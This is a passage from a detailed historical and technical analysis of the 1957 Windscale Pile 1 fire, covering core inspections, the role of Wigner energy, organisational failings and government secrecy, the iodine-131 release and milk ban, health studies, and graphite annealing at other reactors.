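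The first detailed look inside the burnt region came in the summer of 2007. Ervin reports that a team pushed a camera 10 millimetres wide, on a 12-metre tube, past the debris in 52 fuel channels. Some graphite blocks still had sharp edges, but others had lost so much material that openings several inches high joined neighbouring channels. The wall between two fuel channels was originally a little over four inches thick, judging by the dimensions of the core.

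Ervin suggests that the graphite disappeared in three ways. Some of it oxidised, as charcoal does in a barbecue. Steam from the fire hoses may have scoured away more as it rushed through the channels, and collapsing steam bubbles may have worn away the rest. He could not tell how much each contributed. Oxidation seems the easiest way to remove several inches of solid graphite, but some of the gaps may be places where blocks broke or moved. The team found almost no ash, but reactor graphite is so pure that it leaves very little when it burns.

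Molten lead from the isotope channels may also have sped up the oxidation of the graphite. Cross and colleagues note that lead oxide has this effect, and Ervin reports that graphite near re-solidified lead generally had a weathered surface, with sound material a few inches away. The Brookhaven team had worked with clean graphite, so some blocks at Windscale may have begun to react strongly at lower temperatures than its experiments indicate.

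Burning even a small part of the graphite would have added considerable heat to the fire. Gram for gram, burning graphite releases about seven times as much heat as burning uranium. The 150 red-hot channels held about eight tons of uranium, surrounded by nearly 90 tons of graphite. Burning just over one ton of that graphite would have produced as much heat as burning all the uranium.

The damage was nevertheless local. Ervin's colleagues lowered cameras through two holes outside the burnt region and found graphite that looked the same as when it was installed. In the hottest channels, graphite very probably burned with a flame while the fans were on. Some people who have studied the inspections conclude that there was no graphite fire because the moderator as a whole did not catch fire, but that goes too far. It is uncertain whether the graphite in the hottest channels would have kept burning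 without the uranium, since nearly every channel that was hot enough also contained burning fuel.

### Did stored energy contribute?

World Nuclear News blamed the fire on a "runaway Wigner release" in 2008, and Hampshire treats excess heat in the graphite as one of its main causes. In *Graphite Decommissioning* (2006), a review for EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, Bradbury and Wickham write more cautiously that Wigner energy contributed. Schweitzer and colleagues disagree. They state in their abstract that releases of stored energy neither started the accident nor contributed to it, but in the body of the study they make only the weaker claim that there is no evidence of a significant role.

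In their view, the operation meant to release the Wigner energy caused the fire. The operators heated the fuel too fast with the cooling air off, and the fuel cans burst. This could have happened even if the graphite had stored no energy.

Two arguments about the stored energy support this view. Schweitzer and colleagues found that graphite irradiated at 35–70 °C released at most about 500 J/g by the time it reached 700 °C. This is about a sixtieth of the heat from burning it, so stored energy adds very little once graphite is burning. They also point out that the release alone would usually leave the graphite below 650 °C.

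Both arguments concern the burning of graphite, but the fire probably began in a metal cartridge. The cartridge cans were at risk of breaking at 400–450 °C. Graphite holding 500 J/g could heat itself from 100 °C to those temperatures, so a release too weak to ignite graphite could still have helped to break a can. Much of the stored energy also comes out at around 200 °C, long before graphite burns. Comparing the stored energy with the total heat of the fire therefore overlooks the early period when it mattered most.

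The temperature records suggest that stored energy helped start the fire. Many thermocouples still showed rising temperatures hours after the first heating had ended, most likely because the graphite was releasing stored energy. As a result, the second heating began at a higher temperature than it would have in new graphite, and the fuel afterwards lost heat less easily to its surroundings.

How much this mattered depends on which cartridge failed first. Fission heated the uranium directly, so a rapid second heating could have burst a fuel can with only modest heating from the graphite. The lithium-magnesium cartridges depended much more on the surrounding graphite for their heat. Two megawatts for the six hours of the second heating would have warmed the whole core by only about 20 °C. The operators concentrated the heat in one region, but stored energy probably still supplied much of the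 heat needed to bring the graphite there to 430 °C or more. If isotope cartridges started the fire, Wigner energy was probably one of its main causes.

Gallego and Burchell say that a release of stored energy could also worsen an accident by rapidly heating graphite that is already hot and exposed to air, which makes it oxidise faster. They were writing about accidents in general, but the same effect could have operated at Windscale between the first failures and the open fire. Ervin noticed that damage varied widely between blocks and suggested that differences in stored energy might be the reason. Uneven air flow, molten lead or the position of the burning fuel could also have produced this pattern.

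### What the core could still show

Up to 15 tonnes of fuel remain in Pile 1, along with about 1,700 damaged isotope cartridges. Some evidence of the cause may have survived in cartridges that failed without burning up. Finding fuel cans that had lost their end caps beside sound lithium-magnesium cartridges would favour the committee's account, while finding split lithium-magnesium cans beside intact fuel would favour the other account. One such find would not be enough, because the fire's heat also broke cartridges that did not start it. Investigators would need to see which kind had generally failed at the edges of the burnt region, where temperatures rose only enough to damage the weaker kind.

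The graphite there may also show how hot it got. A day at 250 °C removes most defects with barriers below about 2.0 eV, while a day at 450 °C removes those up to about 2.7 eV. Slowly heating samples from many blocks would therefore show roughly how hot each block had been, based on the temperature at which its sample began to release energy. A wide area of strongly heated graphite without burnt fuel would be good evidence that the Wigner release had run hotter than the thermocouples showed. Lead that had melted and resolidified would be a simpler marker, since it must have reached 327 °C.

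The 2007 survey could not establish what started the fire. It inspected 52 channels, all in row 24, but the thermocouple that first alarmed the staff was at 20/53. The worst of the fuel looked like clinker from a coal fire, so surveyors could identify a destroyed cartridge on camera only by its channel. Chemical analysis could distinguish uranium debris from the remains of isotope cartridges, but could not show when the fuel or isotope cartridges had failed. The fuel probably burned longest around 20/53, so the evidence is likely to be worst where the fire may have started.

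## How far was the organisation to blame?

Whichever cartridge failed first, Penney's committee traced the fire to the second nuclear heating, which it judged "too soon and too rapidly applied". The staff on duty decided to start that heating, but the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale, had given them few written rules and badly placed gauges. Another committee should have studied the recent Wigner energy releases but had not done so. The public read about the staff's mistakes in November 1957 but did not see Penney's full criticism of the organisation until thirty years later.

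### The public account

Macmillan's government published its White Paper, Cmnd. 302, on 8 November 1957. It contained a shortened version of Penney's report and several annexes. In one annex, the Authority attributed the accident partly to inadequate instruments and partly to "faults of judgment by the operating staff", which it blamed in turn on "weaknesses of organisation". Lord Lawson, a former miner, read out the passage in the House of Lords and said it was troubling the workmen and skilled men around Windscale (Hansard, 21 November 1957).

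The Authority had therefore admitted some fault, but "weaknesses of organisation" was vague, whereas the second heating had been carried out by a few people on a particular morning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the press began to look for culprits and in at least one case named a man who had been absent throughout the crisis. The BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire*, a later summary of the day's news, lists human error first, ahead of poor management and faulty instruments.

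Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, tried to soften the charge by telling the Lords that there was "no question of finding fault with any individual" and that every man had done his duty with the instruments and information he had (Hansard). His account is hard to reconcile with "faults of judgment", but it is closer to what Penney had found.

The White Paper fairly summarised what Penney's report said about the physical cause, but it gave much less detail about the organisation and about how dangerous the night of 10 October had been. It omitted, for example, the managers' fear that the whole pile might ignite.

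### Why Macmillan kept the report secret

The Authority wanted to publish the full report. Macmillan thought it had "been prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and refused. His public reason was that it was a technical document about a defence installation and that publishing it would not be in the national interest.

Macmillan also had a private reason. He had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to restore the nuclear cooperation that the McMahon Act had ended. Daxue Sun, an engineer at Sellafield, quotes Macmillan's note that publication "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Macmillan recalled the copies, and even Hinton, who by then ran the electricity industry, could not see one. Officials had also warned Macmillan about public confidence in nuclear power, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale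 accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio report on the papers.

Congress agreed, and the two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958. Nobody can know whether publishing the full report would have stopped it. The way the British handled the matter harmed the staff, because officials let the Americans think that the operators were to blame, as Lowry recounts. The government had a motive for stressing operator error, since a mistake by a few men was less embarrassing than an overstretched organisation, but this does not show that the operators made no error.

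Secrecy also encouraged suspicions that proved wrong. On the day the White Paper appeared, the MP Harold Davies asked whether an unusual experiment had been under way while the people who understood it were elsewhere. Macmillan denied it, and the full report shows that Penney had found no evidence of unauthorised experiments or undisclosed weapon materials.

Whether the government hid the release of polonium is less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* claims that it did so until 1983, because mentioning the release would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. But a minister's answer in Hansard for 1 February 1988 lists two 1958 papers in which Authority staff referred to it, one of them in *Nature*. Specialists could find the information, though few other people would have come across it.

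When the papers became public in January 1988, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told MPs that they contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire. He cited four White Papers published within a year of the fire and some 70 reports overall (Hansard, 25 January 1988). His claim was reasonable about the physics, but it was wrong about the organisation if unfilled posts and unread records played any part in causing the fire. The government still withheld a few papers, and Parkinson would not describe their subject even in general terms.

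### How the staff responded

Tuohy reportedly called the officials who let the Americans blame his staff "a shower of bastards". Other staff defended the decision to heat the pile a second time. Sun prints an exchange from the inquiry in which a witness, asked whether that decision had been right, replied that they had done it several times before "with no serious ill effects". Sun attributes the answer to Penney, which must be a slip, because Penney was chairing the inquiry and had never operated the pile.

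The Authority did not treat its managers as culprits. According to the Tuohy biography, it made Tuohy general manager in October 1958, and Davey became a special adviser to Sir Leonard Owen, a senior Authority engineer, in 1959. Tuohy never received official recognition for fighting the fire. In 1969 he played down his part, writing that somebody else would have taken the same risks.

Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles, was deeply affected. Lorna Arnold has said she wrote her history of the accident because she believed the inquiry had unfairly blamed him and his colleagues. She was the Authority's official historian, so in defending the operators she was also criticising her own employer.

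### What Penney found

Penney's committee reported that the Authority's branches had not made clear which of them was responsible for what. The branches also relied heavily on committees for technical direction. A committee can pool expertise, but each member may assume that somebody else is following a problem.

The works technical committee at Windscale had never discussed the records of the recent Wigner releases, which covered the failed and partial anneals of 1956.

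The committee also found unfilled posts, and one manager responsible for too many reactors. By 1957 Windscale's senior managers were running Calder Hall as well as the piles. Low pay may have made the posts hard to fill. Lord Rea, who lived near the site, told the Lords that the two or three men in charge of 3,000 or 4,000 workers earned roughly what a successful coal miner might. He gave this as an impression and cited no salary figures.

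The committee also criticised the way the piles had been run for years. It saw a tendency to raise temperatures without understanding all the technical factors. Each harmless increase would have made the next look safe, but a modest rise in temperature can greatly speed up the release of stored energy. The cans also had a temperature limit, and the staff could not tell from operating below it how close they were.

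Safety staff were no better organised. David Mosey, in his book on reactor accidents, points out that nobody had clearly defined the separate duties of the chief safety officer, the group medical officer and Windscale's health physics officer. Penney's committee found it unsatisfactory that staff had to work out some of the limits for radioactive contamination "in haste after the accident had happened".

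These criticisms are more credible because they came from insiders. Penney's committee included the deputy director of Harwell and two professors who advised the Authority, and MPs had objected that Penney was too close to the work. Hansard for 29 October 1957 records George Brown asking for a second inquiry under someone less involved, and Macmillan replying that he could think of nobody else with Penney's knowledge who was not directly concerned with running the piles. The committee was evidently willing to criticise the Authority, but its terms of reference covered only the cause of the accident, the response and the consequences, not whether the weapons programme, in which Penney was a leading figure, had demanded too much of the piles.

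### The demand for bomb material

Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992) links the accident to the growing demand for plutonium, polonium and tritium. The engineers had designed the piles to make plutonium, but the bomb designers also needed polonium and, after the government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, tritium. According to the journal editorial that Lowry reprints, isotope cartridges absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed, so from 1953 the operators made up the loss with slightly enriched fuel. By 1957 they were running an ageing core for purposes its designers had not planned.

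Other writers give production pressure an even larger role. Duco (2003), in *Nuclear accidents*, argues that the defence programme's schedule and its shortage of staff, equipment and knowledge made an accident inevitable. The World Socialist Web Site (2008), reviewing a BBC documentary, blames a "flagrant abandonment of safety measures" under government pressure. This charge goes too far, because the staff had a temperature limit and a set of emergency steps, and they followed them. Even the switch to the one-inch tritium cartridge was made partly for safety, for fear of melting lead.

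The need for plutonium also seems unlikely to explain the longer intervals between releases. The two piles were designed to make 100 kilograms of plutonium a year between them, or about one kilogram a week each. Lengthening the interval from 30,000 to 40,000 MWd saves one release in every 120,000 MWd, which is nearly two years of running at 180 megawatts. If a release took a week, each pile gained about one kilogram of plutonium over those two years, or 1 per cent of its output. The operators may instead have lengthened the intervals in the hope of more complete anneals than those of 1956.

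Waiting on 8 October would also have lost little production, about 140 grams of plutonium a day. That was a poor reason to hurry, though the staff may still have felt pressed for time.

Demand probably did more harm through decisions made earlier and at a higher level. Those decisions put a new kind of cartridge into the core ten months before the fire and gave more work to managers who already had too few people. Tritium was needed urgently because Britain was trying to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it. Britain exploded its first true megaton weapon on the day the White Paper was published.

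### What could have gone differently on 8 October?

If operator error was the main fault, a better decision by the staff on duty should have prevented the fire. They could have noticed at 09.00 that many thermocouple readings were still rising, and waited, or they could have restarted the pile and raised its power more slowly. Both options were within their control and they had the readings, so the committee was right to call the second heating a mistake.

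The second heating was a mistake, but other competent staff with the same training would probably have made it too. A second heating had worked before, no written rule forbade it, and the failures of 1956 had made the staff worry about too little heat.

Missing knowledge explains some parts of the accident better than others. Nobody could predict how far a release would spread through Pile 1, and even the secret American data would not have told the staff when to heat the graphite again. If one of the new tritium cartridges failed first, ignorance played a large part.

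The error in the fuel temperatures was different because the Authority already had the information needed to find it. The operators knew where they had concentrated fission and where their thermocouples were, so a physicist could have worked out a correction in an afternoon. Six weeks after the fire, Viscount Stonehaven, who had read only the White Paper, similarly argued in the Lords that if the instruments could not be put in the right place, "a calculated calibration" would be enough to control a release. His argument was reasonable for the fuel but too optimistic for the graphite, where hot spots could lie between thermocouples.

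The best explanation is that the organisation failed to use what it knew. Suppose the works technical committee had gone through the logs in early 1957 and written three rules: no second heating while any thermocouple reading is rising, a maximum rate of heating, and a correction for the position of the fuel gauges. The staff on 8 October would then have needed only to read the instruments and follow the rules, without new science or unusual judgement.

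Reviewing the records would have improved the odds of setting the right rule, but would not have guaranteed it. The logs recorded no disaster, and a committee that saw three harmless second heatings might have approved the practice. It might even have recommended more heat, given the failures of 1956. But the organisation had also failed to meet Phillips's request for more thermocouples, which it could have acted on without hindsight.

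Arnold concluded that the accident "had become inevitable". This is too strong for that particular Tuesday, since waiting a few more hours or heating the graphite more gently might well have avoided it. It is more convincing as a judgement on the next few years, because the graphite was ageing, the intervals between anneals were growing, the method was becoming less reliable, and nobody was clearly responsible for putting those facts together.

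### What changed

The Authority asked for an independent person to draw the lessons, and Macmillan chose Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI. He admitted to the Commons that Fleck had only a general scientific knowledge of the subject, explaining that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. Fleck chaired three committees, which covered the Authority's organisation, its health and safety arrangements, and the technical evidence. The technical committee recommended a Wigner release for Pile 2, but the Authority closed both piles permanently instead, so nobody tested whether better instruments and a revised procedure would have made the operation safe. The closure did little harm to the weapons programme, because eight newer reactors took over the work.

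After Fleck's reports, the Authority set up a central health and safety branch, separate from the managers who had to meet production targets. It also formed committees with people living near its sites. Windscale already had one by 21 November 1957, when Mills conceded that the staff had had to improvise some of their dealings with the district during the accident.

Parliament passed a licensing law for nuclear sites in 1959, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work in 1960. Gausden joined it that year as a principal inspector and became its chief in 1976. John Collier, the Authority's chairman when the papers came out, said the fire had led to the inspectorate and to "a new safety culture". Jenkins (2007), in *Fifty years on, the deadly legacy of Britain's worst nuclear accident*, also attributes the National Radiological Protection Board to the fire, but that link is weaker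 because Parliament created the Board only in 1970.

The 1959 law required anyone who ran a reactor, except the Authority, to have a licence, so it would not have covered the Windscale piles. The Authority's sites did not need licences until 1990.

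## What escaped, and whom did it harm?

Most of the radioactivity left Pile 1 between Thursday afternoon and noon on Friday 11 October 1957. The main danger to the public was iodine-131, which passed through the chimney filters, settled on grass and got into cows' milk. Officials banned the sale of milk along the coast south of Windscale. Researchers have found no clear excess of cancer among local children or the men who fought the fire. A calculation from the total radiation dose nevertheless suggests about 100 cancer deaths over several decades.

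### How much came out

The pile's instruments recorded little about the release, so researchers have estimated it from iodine on the ground and radioactivity in the air. Several towns in Britain and Europe already sampled air through filters to monitor pollution. According to *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale*, Harwell measured the iodine-131, caesium-137 and polonium-210 on these filters after the fire.

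A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays per second. *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957* put the iodine-131 release at 20,000 curies, or 740 TBq. In *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, Garland and Wakeford (2007) used a new analysis of the weather, concluded that the cloud had spread further east than earlier researchers thought, and raised the estimates. Their figure for iodine-131 is 1,800 TBq, and the true amount was probably between about 900 and 3,600 TBq. Iodine-131 decays so fast that 1,800 TBq of it weighs about 0.4 grams.

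The official list also included 600 curies (about 22 TBq) of caesium-137, but no polonium. The caesium figure is probably too low, for the same reason as the old iodine figure. Garland and Wakeford treat iodine, caesium and polonium as the main substances released.

The release had two peaks, one on Thursday evening and overnight, the other from about 06.00 to 10.30 on Friday. Similar amounts probably escaped in each. The second peak began almost three hours before the men turned on the water, so steam from the hoses cannot have caused all of it. It ended about 20 minutes after Tuohy switched off the fans, which fits the view that the loss of air subdued the fire. With the fans off, there was also much less air to carry radioactivity up the chimney.

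A light wind carried the first part of the release north-east, as far as Yorkshire. The wind then changed and blew most of the rest south-east over Lancashire and the Midlands. The cloud reached Belgium late on Friday and Frankfurt late on Saturday. It moved away from Ireland, where many people later blamed Windscale for cancers and for cases of Down's syndrome around Dundalk. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* calls that belief mistaken.

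### Why the filters let the iodine through

The chimneys were nearly built without filters. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at Harwell, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air went out unfiltered. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him that two tons of air a second would be going up the chimney and said, "Can't filter that," according to Nuclear Engineering International. Price raised his concern with his superiors, and it reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who came back from a visit to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters.

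By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top instead of in the base, which gave the chimneys their odd square heads. Hinton's office called the filters "Cockcroft's follies". NDA's *Sixty two years on* (2019) says they proved their value in the fire.

The filters worked mainly by catching particles. Smoke and dust stick to a filter's fibres, but gas molecules mostly pass between them. Iodine boils at 184 °C, so it left the burning fuel as a vapour, and it was so dilute that much of it did not condense as the air cooled. Organic iodine compounds, such as methyl iodide, are even harder to catch. Schomäcker, Sudbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Airborne Radioiodine*, explain that such volatile forms get through standard filters, and think that Windscale released elemental iodine and possibly organic iodine. Garland and Wakeford allow that some iodine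 escaped in a form their estimate does not cover, but expect the amount to be small.

The fraction of the reactor's iodine-131 that escaped was about 100 times the fraction of its strontium. The filters alone do not explain this difference. Strontium forms an oxide that stays solid at the temperature of the fire, so most of it probably never left the fuel.

Strontium measurements on nearby farms also show that radioactivity was escaping before the fire. In November 1957, strontium-89 was about 40 times as active as strontium-90 in material from the fire, while in older deposits their activities were about equal. Within two miles of the works the ratio was generally below 2, so less than 3 per cent of the strontium-90 there came from the fire. A likely source of the rest is the uranium oxide particles that Windscale had released in earlier years. Those releases peaked in 1954, according to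 *Further consideration of the incidence of cancers around the nuclear installations* (2016), a report by COMARE, the committee that advises the British government on radiation and health.

### A limit for milk

The body concentrates iodine in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck. A cow grazes a large area of grass each day and passes some of the iodine on it into her milk. Young children drink a lot of milk and have very small thyroids. Doctors measure the dose to an organ in grays (Gy), or joules of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. Radiation from iodine on the ground gave people in the worst-affected area less than a thousandth of a gray.

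When the first milk results came in on Saturday 12 October, Britain had no limit for iodine in milk. Within hours, Windscale's health physicists and outside experts worked out a limit of 0.1 microcuries (3,700 becquerels) per litre. They chose it to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligrays, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024).

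A rough calculation shows that the limit was reasonable. Suppose that a one-year-old drinks 0.7 litres a day of milk that starts at the limit and improves only because the iodine decays. An atom of iodine-131 lasts 11.5 days on average, so the child swallows

3,700 × 0.7 × 11.5 ≈ 30,000 becquerels

A modern conversion factor of 3.6 micrograys per becquerel gives a thyroid dose of about 110 mGy. Two years after the fire, following a longer study, the Medical Research Council set an emergency thyroid limit of 250 mGy.

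The ban first covered 12 milk producers and soon grew to cover a coastal strip about thirty miles long and 200 square miles in area. Some accounts date the first restrictions to 11 October, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that did not exist until the next day. Laboratories tested more than 3,000 milk samples in six weeks, and farmers poured away some three million litres. The Atomic Energy Authority paid them £60,000. The farmers could safely have turned the milk into cheese or butter, because the iodine would have decayed in storage, but the authorities banned people from consuming it in any form.

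The worst milk contained about 1.4 microcuries of iodine-131 per litre, 14 times the limit. The level then halved in a little under five days, faster than the iodine decayed, partly because rain washed the grass and farmers were moving their cattle on to winter feed. A one-year-old who kept drinking the worst milk would still have received a thyroid dose of roughly 0.9 Gy. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the authorities did not stop children drinking contaminated milk. Tens of thousands of them received more than 1 Gy, and several thousand developed thyroid cancer. Chernobyl released about a thousand times as much iodine-131 as Windscale, so the danger covered a far larger area.

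The Cumberland milk ban came too late for some children. Staff at Windscale measured radioactivity in the thyroids of 125 people who lived downwind, including 29 children. The children's doses were typically a few tens of milligrays, but the highest was 160 mGy, so some had probably drunk local milk. Others who were not measured may have received up to 360 mGy. McNally and colleagues cite an estimate that a fully effective ban would have halved the total thyroid dose in the area.

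Officials lifted the ban within 25 days in most places and after 44 days in the worst. By later standards it should have covered a larger area.

### Thyroid cancer among the exposed children

McNally and colleagues followed people born from 1950 to 1958 in Cumbria (the present county, which includes Cumberland). These people were most at risk because they were seven or younger, or not yet born, when the iodine came down. The researchers used contamination maps from the 1950s to divide the county into three areas, and assigned each child to an area by the mother's address when the child was born. They then searched the cancer registers of England, Wales and Scotland for thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020. The last column below shows the number of cases each group would have had at the rate in the least contaminated area.

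| Contamination | Births, 1950–58 | Thyroid cancers, 1981–2020 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 643 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Intermediate | 4,066 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Lowest | 51,377 | 80 | – |

The rate in the two contaminated areas combined was 0.68 times that in the rest of the county (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.56). The upper end would mean about four extra cases in forty years, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

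Some children had moved house before the fire, and the researchers could not identify who drank local milk. Both problems would tend to hide a real effect. The registers were incomplete before 1981, but other records show very few earlier cases in the county. The researchers also looked at 137,444 people born between 1959 and 1980, after the iodine had decayed. Their rate in the contaminated areas was 1.27 times the rate elsewhere, again within the range of chance. There is therefore no sign that an unusually low natural rate in those areas was masking harm from the fire.

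Something other than the fire must explain most of the excess thyroid cancer that COMARE found in Cumbria in an earlier comparison. People who were under 20 in 1958 and lived in Cumbria when diagnosed had 1.29 times the rate of England outside Cumbria and Lancashire. But the ratio was only 1.12 for the youngest, who should have been most at risk, and it was highest, at 1.49, for people born between 1959 and 1963, too late to be exposed to the iodine. Lancashire, which also lay under the cloud, had no excess.

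Seascale, a village two miles south of the site, has had an unusually high number of leukaemias and related cancers among young people. COMARE considers the radiation doses far too low to explain them and suspects an infection that spread as newcomers arrived in a remote area. A typical young child there received a thyroid dose of about 25 mGy from the fire, roughly what natural radiation gives in 25 years.

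### The men who fought the fire

The workers were closer to the fire but wore respirators, and the site controlled their exposure. Over the 13 weeks that included the fire, 14 men exceeded the normal limit of 3 rem, or 30 millisieverts (mSv). The sievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted for its likely harm. The highest recorded dose was 47 mSv, but Tuohy had thrown away his badge, and his dose may have been higher than recorded.

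McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues followed until 2007 a group of 470 men who had fought the fire or helped to clean up (*Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*). The men died of heart and circulatory disease 20 per cent more often than the population of England and Wales, but at close to the usual rate for north-west England. Their overall mortality did not differ significantly from that of Windscale workers who had not been involved.

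In one comparison, however, men with higher recorded doses from the fire died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those with lower doses. The confidence interval for that ratio ran from 1.05 to 4.52, so the result was only just statistically significant. The researchers also made many comparisons, and one or two were likely to look significant by chance. Different smoking habits in the two groups could also explain the difference.

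The group is too small to show whether the radiation caused extra cancer deaths. If all 470 men had received 47 mSv, the standard risk figure of 5 per cent per sievert would predict about one extra death. No study could detect one extra death among the roughly 100 cancer deaths normally expected over the men's lifetimes.

### A hundred deaths that nobody can find

The estimate of about 100 deaths comes from the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone the cloud reached. For Windscale it is usually put at about 2,000 person-sieverts, most of it in Britain. Multiplying by the same risk figure gives

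2,000 × 0.05 = 100 deaths

Thyroid cancer accounts for few of the predicted deaths because doctors can usually cure it. In the late 1980s Roger Clarke, the director of the National Radiological Protection Board, used the same method to predict about 60 thyroid cancers, only about eight of them in the part of Cumbria within 50 kilometres of the site.

Spread evenly over Britain's 51 million people, 2,000 person-sieverts is about 0.04 mSv each, or roughly a week of natural radiation. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that adds two chances in a million of dying from cancer for each person, or about 100 deaths across the population. A Medical Research Council committee concluded in 1957 that it was "in the highest degree unlikely that any harm has been done" to anybody's health. This agrees with the calculation for any one person, but not for the population as a whole.

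Nobody could detect 100 cancer deaths over fifty years, or two a year, in national statistics. The Irish Times gives almost 153,500 cancer deaths in the United Kingdom in 2005, and chance alone makes a yearly total of that size vary by about 400. Doctors cannot identify the individual victims either, since a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other.

When Garland and Wakeford raised the release estimate, The Guardian reported that the fire might have caused several dozen more cancers than previously thought, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007). This does not follow for iodine because, as COMARE points out, researchers had based the thyroid doses largely on environmental measurements, so a higher release estimate hardly changes them. The higher estimate could matter more for places further east where few people had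 taken measurements.

The larger doubt is whether the risk figure applies to such small doses. It comes mainly from studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whose cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to dose. The evidence is reasonably clear down to about 100 mSv, some 2,500 times the average dose from Windscale. Below that, regulators assume the same proportion holds, which is cautious for protecting people but may overstate the number who die. McNally and colleagues go further and call case numbers calculated this way spurious. They had expected to see some sign of Clarke's eight Cumbrian cases, but saw none. They also point to the Hanford site, which released 15 times as much iodine-131 as Windscale. A study there of 3,440 people exposed as children, whose thyroid doses averaged 174 mGy, found little evidence that the radiation had caused thyroid cancer.

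These results count against a high risk from iodine at moderate doses. They are much weaker evidence about the estimated 100 deaths, most of which would come from other cancers and from tiny doses to millions of people outside Cumbria. The fire has killed or will kill about that many people if risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, but it may have killed almost nobody if such doses do no harm.

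## How did other reactors deal with stored energy, and what remains of it today?

Any graphite reactor that runs cool stores Wigner energy, and operators at sites other than Windscale also had to release it. No other anneal is known to have ended in a fire. Some operators found gentler ways to heat the graphite, and one team removed all the fuel first. Designers of power stations avoided most of the problem by running the graphite hot. Much of the energy remains in the Windscale cores because nobody has dismantled them yet.

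### Hanford and Oak Ridge

Most of Hanford's graphite ran hotter than Windscale's. Hanford's cooling water flowed through tubes around the fuel, and the graphite lost its heat to the tubes rather than directly to the water. Gallego and Burchell note that researchers had to put samples in a specially cooled test hole for some of the best-known measurements on graphite irradiated at about 30 °C. Those results show how graphite behaves in a cold reactor, but they don't describe the state of Hanford's own cores. *Thermal Annealing of Graphite Stored Energy*, from General Electric, which ran Hanford, covers samples irradiated at both 30 and 400 °C.

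Hanford's engineers worried first that the graphite could swell and bend the tubes. They mixed carbon dioxide into the helium that filled the core. Carbon dioxide conducts heat less well than helium, so the graphite ran hotter, which repaired some of its damage while the reactor was making plutonium. There was also very little air in the core to feed a fire.

Oak Ridge's Graphite Reactor in Tennessee was more like Windscale in that air cooled it, but it produced only about four megawatts, so its graphite accumulated damage much more slowly. In the year that included the Windscale fire, researchers there measured the energy released by graphite from the reactor's core, according to the laboratory's *Solid State Division Annual Progress Report for Period Ending August 31, 1958*.

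### Brookhaven

The American reactor most similar to the Windscale piles was the air-cooled research reactor at Brookhaven, on Long Island, which ran from 1950 to 1968. Samples from its core were irradiated at 22, 66 and 118 °C, about the same range as in Pile 1. The staff annealed the reactor to reverse the growth of the graphite and release the stored energy. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, they first measured how fast both built up at different temperatures. At Windscale, the systematic measurements came after the first release, which was unexpected.

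Brookhaven researchers also studied how often to anneal. They irradiated samples at 30–40 °C and annealed them at 350 °C, some once and others up to 17 times over the same total exposure. The samples annealed most often kept the least damage, and in the second half of the experiment they stopped growing altogether. *Removal of radiation damage from graphite by alternate reirradiations and low-temperature anneals* gives a simple rule for such cycles:

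1/R = a + bX

Here *R* is the recovery in one cycle, *X* is the exposure since the last anneal, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* set by the annealing temperature. If *b* is positive, as the experiment with repeated anneals implies, each anneal recovers less the longer the reactor has run since the last one. The Windscale operators had doubled their interval from 20,000 to 40,000 MWd before this rule was available. The rule describes radiation damage in general, so stored energy may not follow it exactly.

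The Windscale fire alarmed Brookhaven National Laboratory. By 11 April 1958 the American government's reactor safety committee had received the laboratory's *Stored Energy*, which covered a revised annealing procedure, a plan for fighting a graphite fire in a fuel channel, thermocouple positions, and instruments for detecting failed fuel. McCullough, the committee's chairman, noted that the laboratory had refuelled the reactor with a uranium alloy that resisted oxidation better than the old metal. This was probably the most useful change, since the Windscale fire most likely began in a cartridge rather than in the graphite. The reactor ran for another ten years.

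Annealing left some stored energy in the graphite. Samples taken at the end of one Brookhaven anneal still held between 35 and about 50 calories per gram (roughly 150–210 J/g) after researchers had heated them to 1,000 °C.

### Hot air at Harwell

BEPO and the Windscale piles were the first reactors to be annealed. BEPO's operators at first used the same method as Windscale's, heating the graphite to about 100 °C by fission in still air. The release of stored energy then heated it to 300–400 °C. Since a release usually starts about 50 °C above the working temperature, the graphite where this one began had probably run at about 50 °C or less.

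J. L. Dickson and colleagues described a better method at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958. They blew air preheated to 140 °C steadily through BEPO for the whole anneal. At 140 °C a defect with a barrier of 1.4 eV has a half-life of about 18 minutes, compared with 21 hours at 100 °C, so the most easily released energy soon starts to escape. Because the air was at nearly the same temperature as the graphite, it took away very little heat and the release could continue, whereas cold air would have cooled the graphite and stopped the release.

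If the graphite then heats itself above 140 °C, the same air cools it, and cools it more strongly the hotter it gets. The air also carries the extra heat to blocks further along the channel, which helps the release spread.

Nuclear heating in still air has no such limit, and it heats the fuel first. Preheated air cannot by itself bring the fuel above 140 °C. Operators can measure the air temperature at the inlet instead of guessing how many hours of fission will be enough. If some of the graphite gets too hot, they can turn off the heaters and keep the fans running to blow in cold air.

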